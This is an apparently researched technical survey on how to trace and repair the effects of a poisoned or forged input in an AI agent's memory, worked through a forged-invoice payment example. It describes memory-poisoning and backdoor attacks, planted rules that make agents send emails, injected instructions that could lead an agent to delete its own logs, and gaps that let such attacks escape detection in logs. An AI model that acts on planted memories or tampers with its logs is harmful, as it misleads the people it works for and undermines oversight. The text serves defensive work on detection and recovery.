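| 0.5% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 17.7% |
| 2% | 34.2% |
| 5% | 61.8% |

When a link is missing, the trace cannot follow it to the items beyond. If an item is connected to the source by a single chain of *k* links, and each link is missing with probability *p*, the trace loses the item with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With *k* = 19, the formula gives 9%, 17%, 32% and 62%, close to the measured values. Few of an agent's notes will be nineteen links from their source, and the trace should lose items on shorter chains, like the one from D to M3, less often than the table suggests.

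The study also covered an agent fine-tuned on invalid material. Repairing only the stored items left the false lessons in the weights. When only the weights were repaired, 83.4% of later actions still relied on outdated stored items. A company that fine-tuned its agent on the session logs would need both repairs.

### Keeping what has other support

The first two methods withdraw everything downstream of the bad source. The method of Wang, Yu and colleagues keeps some of it, using the support check described earlier. It also repairs the answer that went wrong, along with the memory:

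1. Build a dependency graph from the logged memories, claims, plans, tool calls and answers.
2. Go back from each faulty memory to the step that produced it, then trace forward to everything that depends on either.
3. Keep any affected item that has support from outside the affected set.
4. Delete the faulty memories. Quarantine an unsupported derived memory if it still contains a detail, such as a number or date, that appears in a faulty memory and in no clean one.
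5. Rerun the affected steps that could have influenced the final answer, and write that answer again.

In one test, a shopping agent had to find the cheapest seller of a product. A poisoned memory listed one store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended another store at $66.95. Deleting the false price would have left the agent without a price to compare. The repair reran the price search, which returned $63.99, and the agent then recommended the right store. None of the competing methods corrected the recommendation in this case.

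The main test used GPT-4o, now an old model, on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. Each case started from a failed run and a list of its faulty memories. A repair *recovered* the case if the agent's new answer was right. Wang, Yu and colleagues then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh copy of the agent and repeated the user's last request. *Recurrence* is the share of recovered cases that failed this second time.

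The strongest competitor was a model acting as judge, which read the failed run and wrote its own repair plan. Two others were adapted from AgentTrace and MemAudit, described in earlier sections. The table's fourth column is a rough estimate of the share of all cases that were right both times. It is the recovery rate multiplied by the share of recovered cases that didn't fail again.

| Method | Recovered (%) | Recurrence (%) | Right both times (%) | Model calls per case |
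|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete retrieved memories | 34.0 | 43.1 | 19 | 4.05 |
| MemAudit, adapted | 32.0 | 29.2 | 23 | 10.43 |
| Full reset | 40.7 | 19.7 | 33 | 4.03 |
| AgentTrace, adapted | 60.7 | 34.1 | 40 | 4.69 |
| Model as judge | 77.3 | 12.1 | 68 | 9.80 |
| Selective replay | 85.3 | 26.6 | 63 | 5.70 |
| The same plan with broad replay | 84.0 | 7.1 | 78 | 24.01 |

Selective replay recovered the most cases and used 41.8% fewer calls than the judge. But its repairs were less likely to last, and the judge got slightly more cases right both times. Broad replay, which reran nearly every kind of step in the failed run, got the most cases right both times. It used about 18 more calls per case than selective replay, or roughly 120 more for each additional lasting repair. The extra calls seem worthwhile where mistakes are serious, as with an agent that pays bills, but perhaps not for an agent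 that recommends shoes.

The average recurrence hides large differences between types of fault:

| Fault | Cases | Recovered (%) | Recurrence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned: a false value in memory | 42 | 81.0 | 0 |
| Stale: an old memory that a failed update left active | 34 | 94.1 | 78.1 |
| Wrong user: a memory about someone else | 34 | 70.6 | 12.5 |
| Summary drift: a mistake made while summarizing | 40 | 95.0 | 15.8 |

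Stale memories account for about 25 of the 34 recurrences. This may be partly because Wang, Yu and colleagues created these cases by reviving the old memory and removing the new one that should have replaced it. If the repair deletes the old memory but doesn't recreate the new one, the agent can still answer correctly from the conversation, but a fresh copy of the agent can rely only on the memory store. The forged invoice is closer to the poisoned cases, none of which recurred.

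How selective replay compares with the judge also depends on the model. With Gemini-3.6-Flash, selective replay recovered 73.3% of cases and the judge 74.0%, with recurrence rates of 9.1% and 10.8% respectively. With Qwen3.6-27B, selective replay did better on both measures. It recovered 66.0% of cases, compared with 61.3% for the judge, and its recurrence rate was 6.1%, compared with 19.6%. On a separate set of 50 cases, most with several poisoned memories each, selective replay with GPT-4o recovered 68% and the judge 26%. Each figure comes from a single run.

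### Is one clean parent enough?

In the main test, the support check passed 141 of the 143 derived memories it examined, and the method quarantined none. Nearly all of the repair therefore came from deleting memories already known to be faulty and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

The check is easy to pass because one clean parent is enough. In the forged invoice example, suppose the company lists M1 as faulty. The method deletes M1 and traces forward to M3. But M3 also has M2 as a parent, and M2 traces back to something the user said, so M3 passes the check and keeps the false account number. The quarantine rule might have caught the number, but it applies only to memories that fail the check.

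Wang, Yu and colleagues call the check "deliberately lenient", and it does protect some harmless memories. In this test, removing it lowered the share of harmless memories that survived from 100% to 98.6% and raised the number of calls from 5.70 to 6.51. Removing it also raised recovery from 85.3% to 88.0%, or about four more recoveries in 150, and hardly changed recurrence.

A better check would look at each fact separately. M2 supports the delivery day in M3 but not the account number, so the repair would keep the day and remove the account number. This is like giving each fact its own provenance expression in a database and setting D to zero. The agent's software would have to store facts separately or record which parent each one came from. A false fact could still pass this check if its corroboration were forged.

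### Repair without provenance

Many agents keep no usable record of where their memories came from, so their operators can judge a memory only by its content or by how it shows up in searches.

Ordinary content filters do badly at this. The developers of *memorywire* score repairs with the formula

recovery = [2 × E × U / (E + U)] × R

where E is the share of planted content removed, U is the share of useful content kept and R measures resistance to the planted content coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score 0. In the 30-entry test from the first section, a collection of content detectors scored 0.036. The detectors look for signs of injected instructions and leaked secrets, and a plausible false fact contains neither. Provenance records gave the best results of the methods tested.

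Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, present a different approach called DREAM. It deletes nothing. Each memory has a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies its score in searches, and DREAM lowers the weights of suspicious memories until the agent no longer retrieves them. It represents each memory as an embedding, adds a little random noise, and scores how well the memory holds up. The score combines three measures:

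- how similar the embedding is to its original version
- how much closer it is to that version than to the average of the whole store
- a second calculation from the first measure, which penalizes large changes more sharply

A memory that scores far enough below the average becomes suspicious. In each round, DREAM multiplies the weight of a suspicious memory by e^(−λ), where

λ = λ₀ × (1 + k × s) × (1 − c)

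Here *s* is the level of suspicion and *c* reflects how useful the memory has been in past tasks. With λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10, the best settings for one of the test agents, a memory with maximum suspicion and no record of usefulness falls to about 1% of its previous weight in one round. Stable memories that have proved useful regain weight. As written, the rule also lowers the weight of harmless memories that the agent seldom uses, by about a third per round when *c* is 0.

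DREAM did well against known attacks. For an agent that answers questions about hospital records, it cut the success rate of a backdoor attack from 100% to 2.1% with GPT-5.4-mini, and raised accuracy on normal questions from 71% to 85%. It cut MINJA's success rate from 91% to 1.6% for the same agent and from 91% to 12% for a general question-answering agent. Liu and colleagues assume that only a small fraction of the memories are malicious.

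It would probably not help with the forged invoice. The random noise is equally strong in every direction, so on average the first and third measures depend only on an embedding's length, not on its direction, which carries most of the meaning. The second measure depends on how close a memory is to the average of the store. A note with the false account number would have almost the same embedding as one with the real number, and so almost the same score. M1 might even gain weight, because the agent used it for a payment that seemed to succeed.

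DREAM is more useful when an operator suspects an attack but doesn't know which memories are bad. If the company has no provenance records but knows that 4471 is false, searching the store for that number would be a better start.

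## Dealing with actions already taken outside the agent

Cleaning M1 and M3 stops the agent from using the false account again, but the payment (A1) has already gone out and the check on the supplier's bank details (A2) is still closed. Restoring the agent's memory doesn't reverse the payment or reopen the check, because the bank and the company's checking system keep their own records.

Restoring the agent's memory can cause a second loss. If the company rolls the agent back to a point before session 2, the agent has no record of having paid and may pay the bill again. Ding and colleagues list duplicated irreversible actions after a restart as a failure of always-on agents. The repaired memory should therefore record that A1 happened and was a mistake.

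*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) describes the most cautious approach. Its tool reviews a run that has gone off course and rolls back the message history only if the agent did nothing but read. If the agent changed anything in an outside system, the tool hands the case to a person. A person would therefore have to handle nearly every case involving an agent that pays bills.

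### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

A less drastic policy has to distinguish between actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action *reversible* if a second action cancels it exactly, *compensable* if it can't be cancelled exactly but a further action leads to an acceptable state, and *irreversible* if neither is possible or the cost is prohibitive. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives examples from office software: ticking a box on an unsubmitted form is reversible, sending a wrong notice is compensable because a cancellation can follow, and completing a financial settlement is irreversible.

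Few actions are exactly reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact reversal. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A sent email fails the third condition once its recipient has read it, even if the agent later deletes the message.

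Even a private file can be hard to restore. In one test, restoring the saved copy erased edits that a colleague had made after the agent's. Merging the versions worked when the two had changed separate paragraphs, but not when their edits overlapped. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so such a match doesn't prove that a repair was harmless.

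Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 tools that agents can call. They put 203 above the lowest, read-only class, and 115 of those (57%) in the most severe class. These ratings are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more severe class.

### How the class changes with time

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, but the release of a wire transfer as irreversible. A1 could pass through all three classes, with details that depend on the bank and the type of payment:

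| State of A1 | Class | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled but not sent | Reversible | Cancel it |
| Sent, with the money still in the forger's account | Compensable, if the other bank cooperates | Ask its bank to recall the money |
| Settled, with the money withdrawn | Irreversible | Dispute the payment, claim on insurance or accept the loss |

Because of these deadlines, the company should pause every reachable action that is still pending before it starts the reruns. It can find the reachable set from its records, but testing which actions D changed takes longer, and a payment to the forger could settle in the meantime. Delaying a legitimate payment for an afternoon usually does little harm.

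### Sagas

Database researchers met the problem of compensation in the 1980s. A long transaction, such as booking five flights for a customer who pauses between choices, would lock other customers out if the database treated it as a single unit. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting it into a *saga*, a series of short transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each one that might need undoing has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. The database guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

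T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the saga stops after step *j*,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

A compensating transaction reverses a step's effect without restoring the old state. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, the saga adds one, and then another customer makes one, bringing the total to 102. To cancel the saga's reservation, the compensating transaction subtracts one, leaving 101. Resetting the total to 100 would erase the other customer's reservation.

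If session 2 were a saga, T₁ would be making the payment and T₂ would be closing the check. The compensation would reopen the check and then recall the payment. This order makes sense here because an open check can stop another payment while the company waits for the bank.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest sending a second letter to correct a mistaken one and stopping payment on a check, but note that it may be impossible to undo the firing of a missile. Other transactions can also read a saga's partial results, so compensating for one of its steps does not correct a decision that someone has already based on that step.

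Programmers write a saga's compensations in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using a language model to find the compensating call and its inputs, because the model could invent either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts the compensation in the policy that permits the action, and requires explicit permission for any action that has no compensation.

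A compensation can also run twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated services that carried out an action but whose confirmation never arrived. Simple retrying duplicated the action in 53% of trials. An *idempotency key*, a label that lets a service recognize a repeated request, prevented all duplicates where the service supported it. For wire transfers, this cut the rate from 35% to zero. But only three of the twelve tasks used such a service, so 45% of all trials still produced duplicates. The models tested were small, but the duplicates came mainly from the retry rule and the services. A company that retries a refund without a key could also pay it twice.

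### Cordon: holding actions until the task ends

Canceling a payment is easier before it leaves the company. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that sits between an agent and its tools and treats a whole task as one transaction:

1. It makes file changes in a separate copy of the workspace.
2. It puts outside actions, such as messages, in an *outbox* without sending them.
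3. It records which earlier results each new result or action came from.
4. Before anything takes effect, it checks the whole chain against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
5. If the chain passes, Cordon *commits* the task by applying the file changes and releasing the outbox. Otherwise it *aborts* and discards both.

Checking the chain of actions can reveal a problem that no single step shows. For example, an agent might read logs that contain a secret key, summarize them and post the summary to a chat channel, which could expose the key.

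In 45 risky workflows, an unprotected agent carried out the harmful action every time. Defenses modeled on existing tools stopped 14 of these actions, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around five kinds of risk, including leaked secrets and mass deletions, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds. None of Cordon's listed rules checks whether a fact is true, so Cordon might have let A1 through unless the company's policy required approval for payments.

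With one approval per workflow and a reviewer who approved everything, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, about 23% longer. A manager who replied the next morning would add a far longer delay. An agent that needs an answer to an email before it can continue could not finish, because the email stays in the outbox until the task ends. On two sets of ordinary tasks, however, Cordon did not lower the success rate.

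Once Cordon releases an action, it can only record the action for audit or compensation. If the company discovers the forgery after session 2 has committed, the outbox no longer helps.

### MemTX: sorting what came from a withdrawn belief

MemTX deals with that later discovery. When someone withdraws a stored belief, the system follows its recorded descendants and treats each according to its type, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, explain:

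- It revokes beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries, profiles, index entries and shared copies until someone rebuilds them from sources that are still valid.
- It marks reversible actions for compensation.
- It records irreversible actions as *leaked*.

If the company withdrew M1, MemTX would quarantine M3, mark A2 for compensation and record A1 as leaked. It would also record the warehouse email (A3) as leaked, because the email was derived from M3 and can't be unsent. The email was correct, so a person would have to remove it from the list of damage.

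MemTX also tries to prevent such actions by blocking irreversible calls while a draft belief is awaiting checks on its source's authority and on conflicts with existing beliefs. In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX allowed no irreversible action based on a wrong value with any of five models. The eight alternatives allowed such actions in 12.5% to 50% of episodes, depending on the method and model. On a broader set of 90 tasks, MemTX had the highest success rate with four of the five models. With the fifth and strongest, GPT-5.5, it completed 75.6% of tasks, statistically tied with the best alternative at 77.8%.

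These results are better evidence for prevention than for repair. MemTX logs that someone must compensate for an action but doesn't carry out the compensation. Li and colleagues checked 5.5 million states of a reduced version of the system and found no descendant missing from the repair log, but the check covered only links the system had recorded. In one group of tests, agents copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every method failed in every case, and GPT-5.5 had not declared the source.

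Each tool also has a fixed class. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't cover actions whose class changes, such as a refund that settles. A company using MemTX would have to check whether a "leaked" payment could still be canceled.

MemTX used up to 14% more tokens than the alternatives on three of the models. A stricter setting gave the agent only beliefs that had passed the highest level of checks. When few existing notes had reached that level, the agent failed 13 to 17 more of 56 harder tasks, largely because it couldn't see information it needed.

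### DART: whether a partial rollback still makes sense

Redoing only the step that went wrong can fail if a later step has already acted outside the agent. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling agent that first reads three people's calendars and proposes times, then picks one and sends invitations. If the calendar data turns out to be stale, the software can restore the first step and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, possibly for a time that isn't on the new list.

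DART allows a partial rollback only if it can answer four questions:

1. Which occurrence of which step failed?
2. At what points did that step reach a complete result from which it could safely resume?
3. Which saved states match those points?
4. Can the software restore one of them without invalidating finished work that used the step's output, or crossing an effect that policy says it can't undo?

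It then restores the latest state that passes. If none does, it refuses the rollback and falls back to rerunning the whole task.

Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks in which the repair had to preserve later work. DART completed the task every time, while rolling back to the start of the failed step never did. DART repeated one or two actions and took about 1 to 3 seconds, compared with roughly 16 to 29 actions and 21 to 35 seconds for a full rerun.

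Across these and two further areas, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and refused 12. An audit found no unsafe rollbacks and no mistaken refusals, but it relied on specifications that people had reviewed in advance, not on independent judges. Even if the 35 rollbacks were a random sample, finding no unsafe ones would be consistent with an unsafe rate of up to about 8%.

DART's bookkeeping took less than 50 milliseconds per task in the two areas measured. The larger burden is on people, who must review the possible stopping points, inputs, outputs and effects of every kind of step. DART responds only to visible failures such as timeouts, so someone would have to report the forged invoice to it.

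In the invoice example, DART's test would not allow session 1 to be rolled back alone, because session 2 had already used M1 to pay and to close the check. Yang and colleagues regard a full rerun as the safe alternative. With real payments and invitations, a rerun is safe only if the company blocks duplicates, because the agent would otherwise send them again.

### When the trail leaves the company

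Suppose M3 had also gone to a sister company, whose agent copied the false account number into its records. The message would start a new chain of influenced decisions there. The first company could correct its copy of M3, but it couldn't search the other company's memory or reverse its payments.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organization governs every agent and can act on all of them. In the second, several organizations share agreed rules, but none can act on another's systems. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company can directly trace and repair the effects of a corrupted input only in the first setting. In the second, members could agree in advance to answer each other's recall notices.

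Agents inside one company can also spread an error through a shared store. Shen and colleagues point out that a second agent can review independently only if its own search doesn't return the same revoked fact. If the reviewing agent also retrieves M1, its approval of the payment adds no evidence.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* proposes that repair across agents should have three separate steps: notifying a recipient, getting an acknowledgment that the item is invalid, and verifying that the item's influence is gone. A delivery receipt would confirm only the notification. The survey adds that evidence from the attacks and failures it reviews doesn't yet establish how to notify users across agent boundaries.

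A useful notice would identify the original message and its false statement so that the recipient can search its records. The sender would also ask what the recipient did with the information and whom it told. The notice should include an identifier that the recipient can trace, which depends on what the sender logged. But a message announcing that a supplier's bank details have changed looks just like the original forgery, so the recipient should confirm it through a contact it already had and shouldn't let its agent apply the correction automatically.

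### Finishing the forged-invoice case

The company can now deal with the three actions:

| Action | What to do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A2, closing the check | Reopen it first and block payments to account 4471 | The agent may have made other payments while the check was closed |
| A1, payment | Cancel or recall it if possible, and otherwise dispute it | The forger may have withdrawn the money, or a retry may create a second claim |
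| A3, warehouse email | Leave it alone | A needless correction could confuse the warehouse |

Reopening the check restores the safeguard but doesn't reverse anything that happened while it was closed. The company should therefore also trace forward from A2 and review every payment to this supplier since the agent closed the check.

Software can prepare most of this work, but people have to decide:

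- whether the evidence of forgery is strong enough to dispute the payment
- how to confirm the supplier's real account without relying on the invoice or any note made from it
- whether to pay the supplier now or wait for the bank to return the money
- when to stop pursuing the money and accept the loss
- whom to notify, and how much to disclose
- whether the agent may keep making payments in the meantime.

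## What an agent must log for recovery to be possible

The company needs the bank's reference number to dispute the payment (A1). To connect the payment to the forged invoice (D), it needs records showing that session 1 had D in its prompt when it wrote the note M1, and that session 2 had M1 in its prompt. An ordinary log of tool calls may contain none of this.

### Events without the links between them

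Jun Wen Leong's *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, the study with the two identical logs, models a session as a graph whose nodes are memory writes, retrievals, processing steps and actions. Each node has a type, a time and a mark for whether it produced a logged tool call. An edge from one node to another means that the second used the first one's output. By Leong's definition, a log of tool-call names and times shows some of the nodes and their order, but none of the edges.

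An investigator who infers the edges from the order can therefore link an action to a memory the agent read but didn't use, or miss a memory the agent acted on because no logged call retrieved it. Both mistakes can happen in the same session. In one of Leong's experiments, the software placed a planted rule directly in the prompt, and the attack succeeded 40 times. In 12 of those cases, the agent also looked up harmless facts before sending the email, so an investigator relying on the log would have blamed the wrong memory.

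Reading a memory before acting is also common in ordinary work. Leong ran 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, in which the agent had to email its team and had up to five stored facts, such as deadlines. The agent read a stored fact before sending the email in 24.7% of sessions when looking at memory was optional, and in 57.6% when the instructions required it. Excluding the quarter of sessions with no stored facts, where this pattern never appeared, raises the rates to about 33% and 77%. Leong recommended using the pattern as a first filter for attacks in an earlier version of the study, but has withdrawn that advice.

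The log is less complete when the agent's software retrieves memories automatically. In one arm of a test with GPT-4.1, now an old model, the agent searched its memory with a tool, and the log contained a read of the planted item in all 80 successful attacks. In the other arm, the software ran the search and added the results to the prompt, and the log contained no such read in any of the 141 successful attacks. Leong treats this comparison as preliminary because the successes came from few distinct scenarios and the prompts differed slightly between the arms. But the missing reads follow from the design, since the agent made no call for the log to record.

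Every route from the memory store to an action must pass through a logged retrieval to guarantee that the log has an entry for every action that relied on a stored memory. Suppose the company's agent can find M1 with a search tool, but its software also loads recent notes at the start of each session. Logging the search tool covers only the first route, but the company can cover the second by having the software log its own retrievals. Even then, the log shows only that M1 was available to the agent, so the investigator still needs the content comparisons and reruns described earlier.

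Gaps in Leong's own records show how easily a log can leave out something that matters later:

- The test software saved what the agent read from memory but not what it wrote there. In one condition the agent saved something in 87 of 108 sessions, and nobody can now tell what.
- A model can request several tool calls in one response, and the log didn't mark which response each call came from. In up to 140 of 324 sessions, it is unclear whether the agent had seen the result of a memory lookup before it drafted the email.
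- During those 324 sessions the provider reported three different backend configurations, although the model's name never changed.
- A digital fingerprint meant to confirm that prompts matched covered only the system instructions, so it missed differences elsewhere in the prompt.

### What each task requires

The fields that a company needs depend on what it will have to do after finding a corrupted input.

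| Task | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Find what was reachable | An identifier and version for every item in each prompt, including automatic retrievals and summaries, and an identifier for the model call | The trace stops early, or takes in everything that happened later |
| Run a decision again | The exact model input, the model version and backend, the settings, the tool definitions and the tool results | The rerun tests a different decision |
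| Repair memory | The parents of each stored item, the step that wrote it, and any value it overwrote or deleted | Bad copies stay in use, or good content is lost |
| Undo outside effects | The outside system's transaction identifier, the earlier state, a reversal method and its deadline | Nobody can find the action or knows how to reverse it |

Each edit to a stored item should create a new version, and the prompt record should name the version that the agent saw. Suppose someone corrects M1 after the payment. If the prompt record contains only the identifier "M1", the investigator would find a note with the right account number, and the payment would look like an unrelated mistake.

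The same applies to items that never reach the memory store. When the software compacts a long conversation, it should give the summary its own identifier and record which messages the summary replaced. An operator can keep that record even for summaries it cannot read, such as Codex's encrypted ones. When the software clears an old tool result, it should log when it removed the result from the prompt, because later model calls could no longer draw on it directly.

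The log should also cover model calls that led to no action, such as a decision not to open a check. With the full prompt logged, the company can rerun the decision without D and find out whether the agent would have opened one.

Some of these fields must come from outside the agent's software. Only the bank can supply its payment reference, and only a person or a written policy can set in advance how the company reverses a payment. Other fields can't be reconstructed later. If a program overwrites an old value without saving it, the company can recover that value only if a backup from before the change exists.

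The software that runs the agent should write these records because it builds the prompt and can log exactly what went into it. The model's own citations can be wrong, but they are still worth saving in a separate field.

### The record for payment A1

A full record of the payment might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | A1: pay €12,400 to account 4471 |
| Time | 10 March, 09:14:05 |
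| Model call | Session 2, call 7; the only tool call in that response |
| Items in the prompt | Instructions (version 12), the user's request, M1 (version 1), two tool results |
| How M1 got there | Automatic search at the start of the session |
| Exact input | Link to the stored copy, with its fingerprint |
| Model | Name, version, backend identifier, temperature, seed, tool definitions (version 5) |
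| Tool result | Payment accepted |
| Bank's reference | P-88213 |
| Idempotency key | S2-7-A1 |
| State before | Supplier's bill open, nothing paid |
| Reversal | Cancel before 16:00; after that, ask the bank to recall the money |
| Person to contact | Head of accounts |

M1 has its own record. It was new, so it replaced no earlier value, and its parents are the items in session 1's prompt, including D and the user's message. An investigator can start from the payment and follow the links to M1 and then to D.

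To trace forward from D, the company needs the same information indexed from each item to the calls that had it in their prompts. The entry for D leads to the call in session 1 that wrote M1 and M2. The entry for M1 leads to the payment, the closing of the check (A2) and the weekly job that wrote M3. Building this index as the agent runs avoids searching every stored prompt during an emergency.

If someone discovers the forgery at noon on 10 March, the company has four hours to cancel the payment, and the person on duty can look up how in the record. The reversal field describes what was possible when the agent paid, so that person still has to ask the bank for the payment's current status.

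### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

Many companies already log their software's activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that lets different monitoring tools exchange data. Its basic record is a *span*, which describes one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the names and meanings of span fields for AI systems. The April 2026 version covers model calls, embeddings, retrievals and tool calls.

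The standard can record much of what the table requires. A span for a model call can hold the model's name, its temperature and seed, and all the input messages. Retrieval has its own type of span, so software that fetches memories automatically can log each retrieval, as Leong recommends. But nearly all the content is optional. OpenTelemetry advises tool makers to leave out messages, system instructions and model outputs by default, and makes tool arguments, tool results and lists of retrieved documents opt-in. With only the required and recommended fields, the record of A1 would contain the payment tool's name and the time of the call, but not the account number.

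Even with everything turned on, the log has other gaps. Under the standard, an entry for a retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, but it need not include a version. Tools may shorten recorded messages, so a rerun could use a different prompt from the original. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span, which would also keep sensitive text out of the monitoring system. The April version did not define a common format for these references but listed it as future work.

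Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their spans, the records of individual operations. A sample is enough to measure how fast a service runs, but not to trace an invoice's influence on later decisions, because a missing span breaks the chain. OpenTelemetry therefore advises that the function that uploads content should run even when the system doesn't keep the span. A company that relies on these records should keep the span for every operation that reads or writes memory or takes an outside action.

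OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 of the general conventions had moved everything on generative AI to a separate repository. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, has a notice that it is no longer maintained. As of August 21, the new repository had no official release and its status was still "Development", according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The conventions now also cover memory operations, and capturing content is still optional. Field names can change between versions, so a company that keeps logs for years should also save the version of the conventions that each record follows.

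### PROV-AGENT

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C's PROV provenance model so that an agent's prompts, responses and tool calls belong to the same graph as the data and ordinary programs around the agent. A programmer adds one line of code above each tool and wraps the model. The system then records the tool's inputs and outputs, the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature. If a tool called a model, the graph links the two.

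The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it, a physics model predicts the effect of different settings, and an agent chooses the settings for the next layer. The agent also sees its earlier choices, so one bad choice can affect thousands of later layers. A query on the graph can trace a faulty decision back through the prompt and the physics model to the sensor data, and another can trace it forward to the later decisions and results.

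This is close to what an investigator of the forged invoice would need, but there is little evidence that it works in practice. Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They demonstrate five kinds of query on a workflow that imitates the printer's, and they report no measurements of accuracy or overhead. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The first implementation also stores only an identifier and a name for the agent, although the model can record the version of the agent's software and tools.

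The table compares both designs with the fields that recovery requires.

| Field | OpenTelemetry, April 2026 | PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the prompt | Optional identifiers for retrieved documents | Inputs of each tool, and the prompt as a single item |
| Version of each item | Not required | Not described |
| Exact input and tool results | Optional, off by default | Recorded |
| Model and settings | Name, temperature, seed and others | Name, provider, temperature and others |
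| Parents of a stored memory | No field | Possible through general links between inputs and outputs |
| Overwritten or deleted values | No field | Not described |
| Outside transaction identifier | Only if the tool result contains it | Only if the tool output contains it |
| Reversal method | No field | Not described |

Both can help to reconstruct a run, but neither was designed for repair. A company could add the missing fields itself. They would fit fairly naturally into PROV-AGENT, because the W3C model it builds on already has relations for one item revising another and for an item ceasing to be valid. Getting every component to fill in the fields is harder, and the repair methods described earlier assume that every component does.

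### Protecting the log from changes

A log is useful evidence only if nobody has altered it. An agent that can run commands on the computer holding its log could delete entries by accident, or because it followed instructions in a corrupted input. The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to a separate system where the agent's account can add entries but not change or delete them.

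Cryptography can then make later changes visible. If rᵢ is the *i*-th record and H is the function that computes a hash, or fingerprint, the system stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means joining the two texts. Each fingerprint thus depends on every record before it. If someone changes the account number in record 50, h₅₀ no longer matches, and neither does any later value. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints from record 50 onward, or simply cut off the end. The company should therefore send the latest value to an outside party at regular intervals, for instance every hour. Anyone can then check the log against the last value sent, and only changes to the records since then could escape notice.

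MemLineage's signed log uses a more complex structure for the same purpose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues list the rarity of such protection as one of the three main gaps in the work they surveyed.

A chain of fingerprints can't reveal a record that was false when the software wrote it or an event the software never recorded, but comparing the log with outside records can. If the bank statement lists a payment that has no entry in the agent's log, the log is incomplete, and the company should not rely on it to declare anything unaffected.

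### How long to keep the records

The company has to keep its records longer than a corrupted input can go unnoticed. Suppose it pays the supplier once a year. The agent reads D in March and writes M1, and the payment goes out the following February. If the company deletes its logs after six months, the record of session 1 disappears in September, five months before any harm occurs. The investigator would find M1 in the memory store but no record of where it came from.

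A fixed period counted from the date of each record works badly for this reason. A better rule starts the clock when the item's influence ends:

keep until = last use of the item or any descendant + longest expected delay before discovery

As long as the agent can retrieve M1 or M3, the company keeps the record that links them to D. If it deletes both notes, the allowance for discovery runs from the last action based on either. That allowance should be at least as long as a supplier, customer or auditor usually takes to notice a mistake. Suppose discovery delays after the last use averaged 90 days and followed an exponential distribution. With a 180-day allowance, the company would delete the record before the mistake was discovered in e⁻² of cases, or about 14%. With a one-year allowance, this would happen in under 2% of cases.

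Rollback also requires a checkpoint of the memory store from before the corruption. The company can keep fewer checkpoints as they age, such as daily ones for a month and monthly ones after that, if it also keeps the record of every change since each checkpoint.

### What storage costs

Saving the whole prompt at every step sounds expensive because the prompt keeps growing. Suppose a session has 100 model calls. The first prompt contains 10,000 tokens, and each later one is 1,000 tokens longer. The total is

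100 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 5,950,000 tokens

At about four bytes per token, that comes to 24 MB. A company that runs 1,000 such sessions a day would store about 24 GB a day, or 8.8 TB a year.

Almost all of this is repetition, since each prompt contains the previous one plus a little new text. The company can instead store each message once and record each prompt as "the previous prompt plus this message". The session then needs about 110,000 tokens, or 0.44 MB, which is 54 times less. A year's sessions would take about 160 GB.

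Large cloud providers charge roughly 2 cents per gigabyte per month for ordinary storage. At that price, a year's records would cost about $174 a month to keep in full and $3.20 a month to keep without the repetition. Monitoring services can charge much more because they also make the data searchable, which is another reason to store the bulky content elsewhere.

The estimate covers only text. An agent that works by looking at a screen might save 100 images of 200 KB per session. That adds 20 MB per session and 7.3 TB a year, and most of the images will differ from one another.

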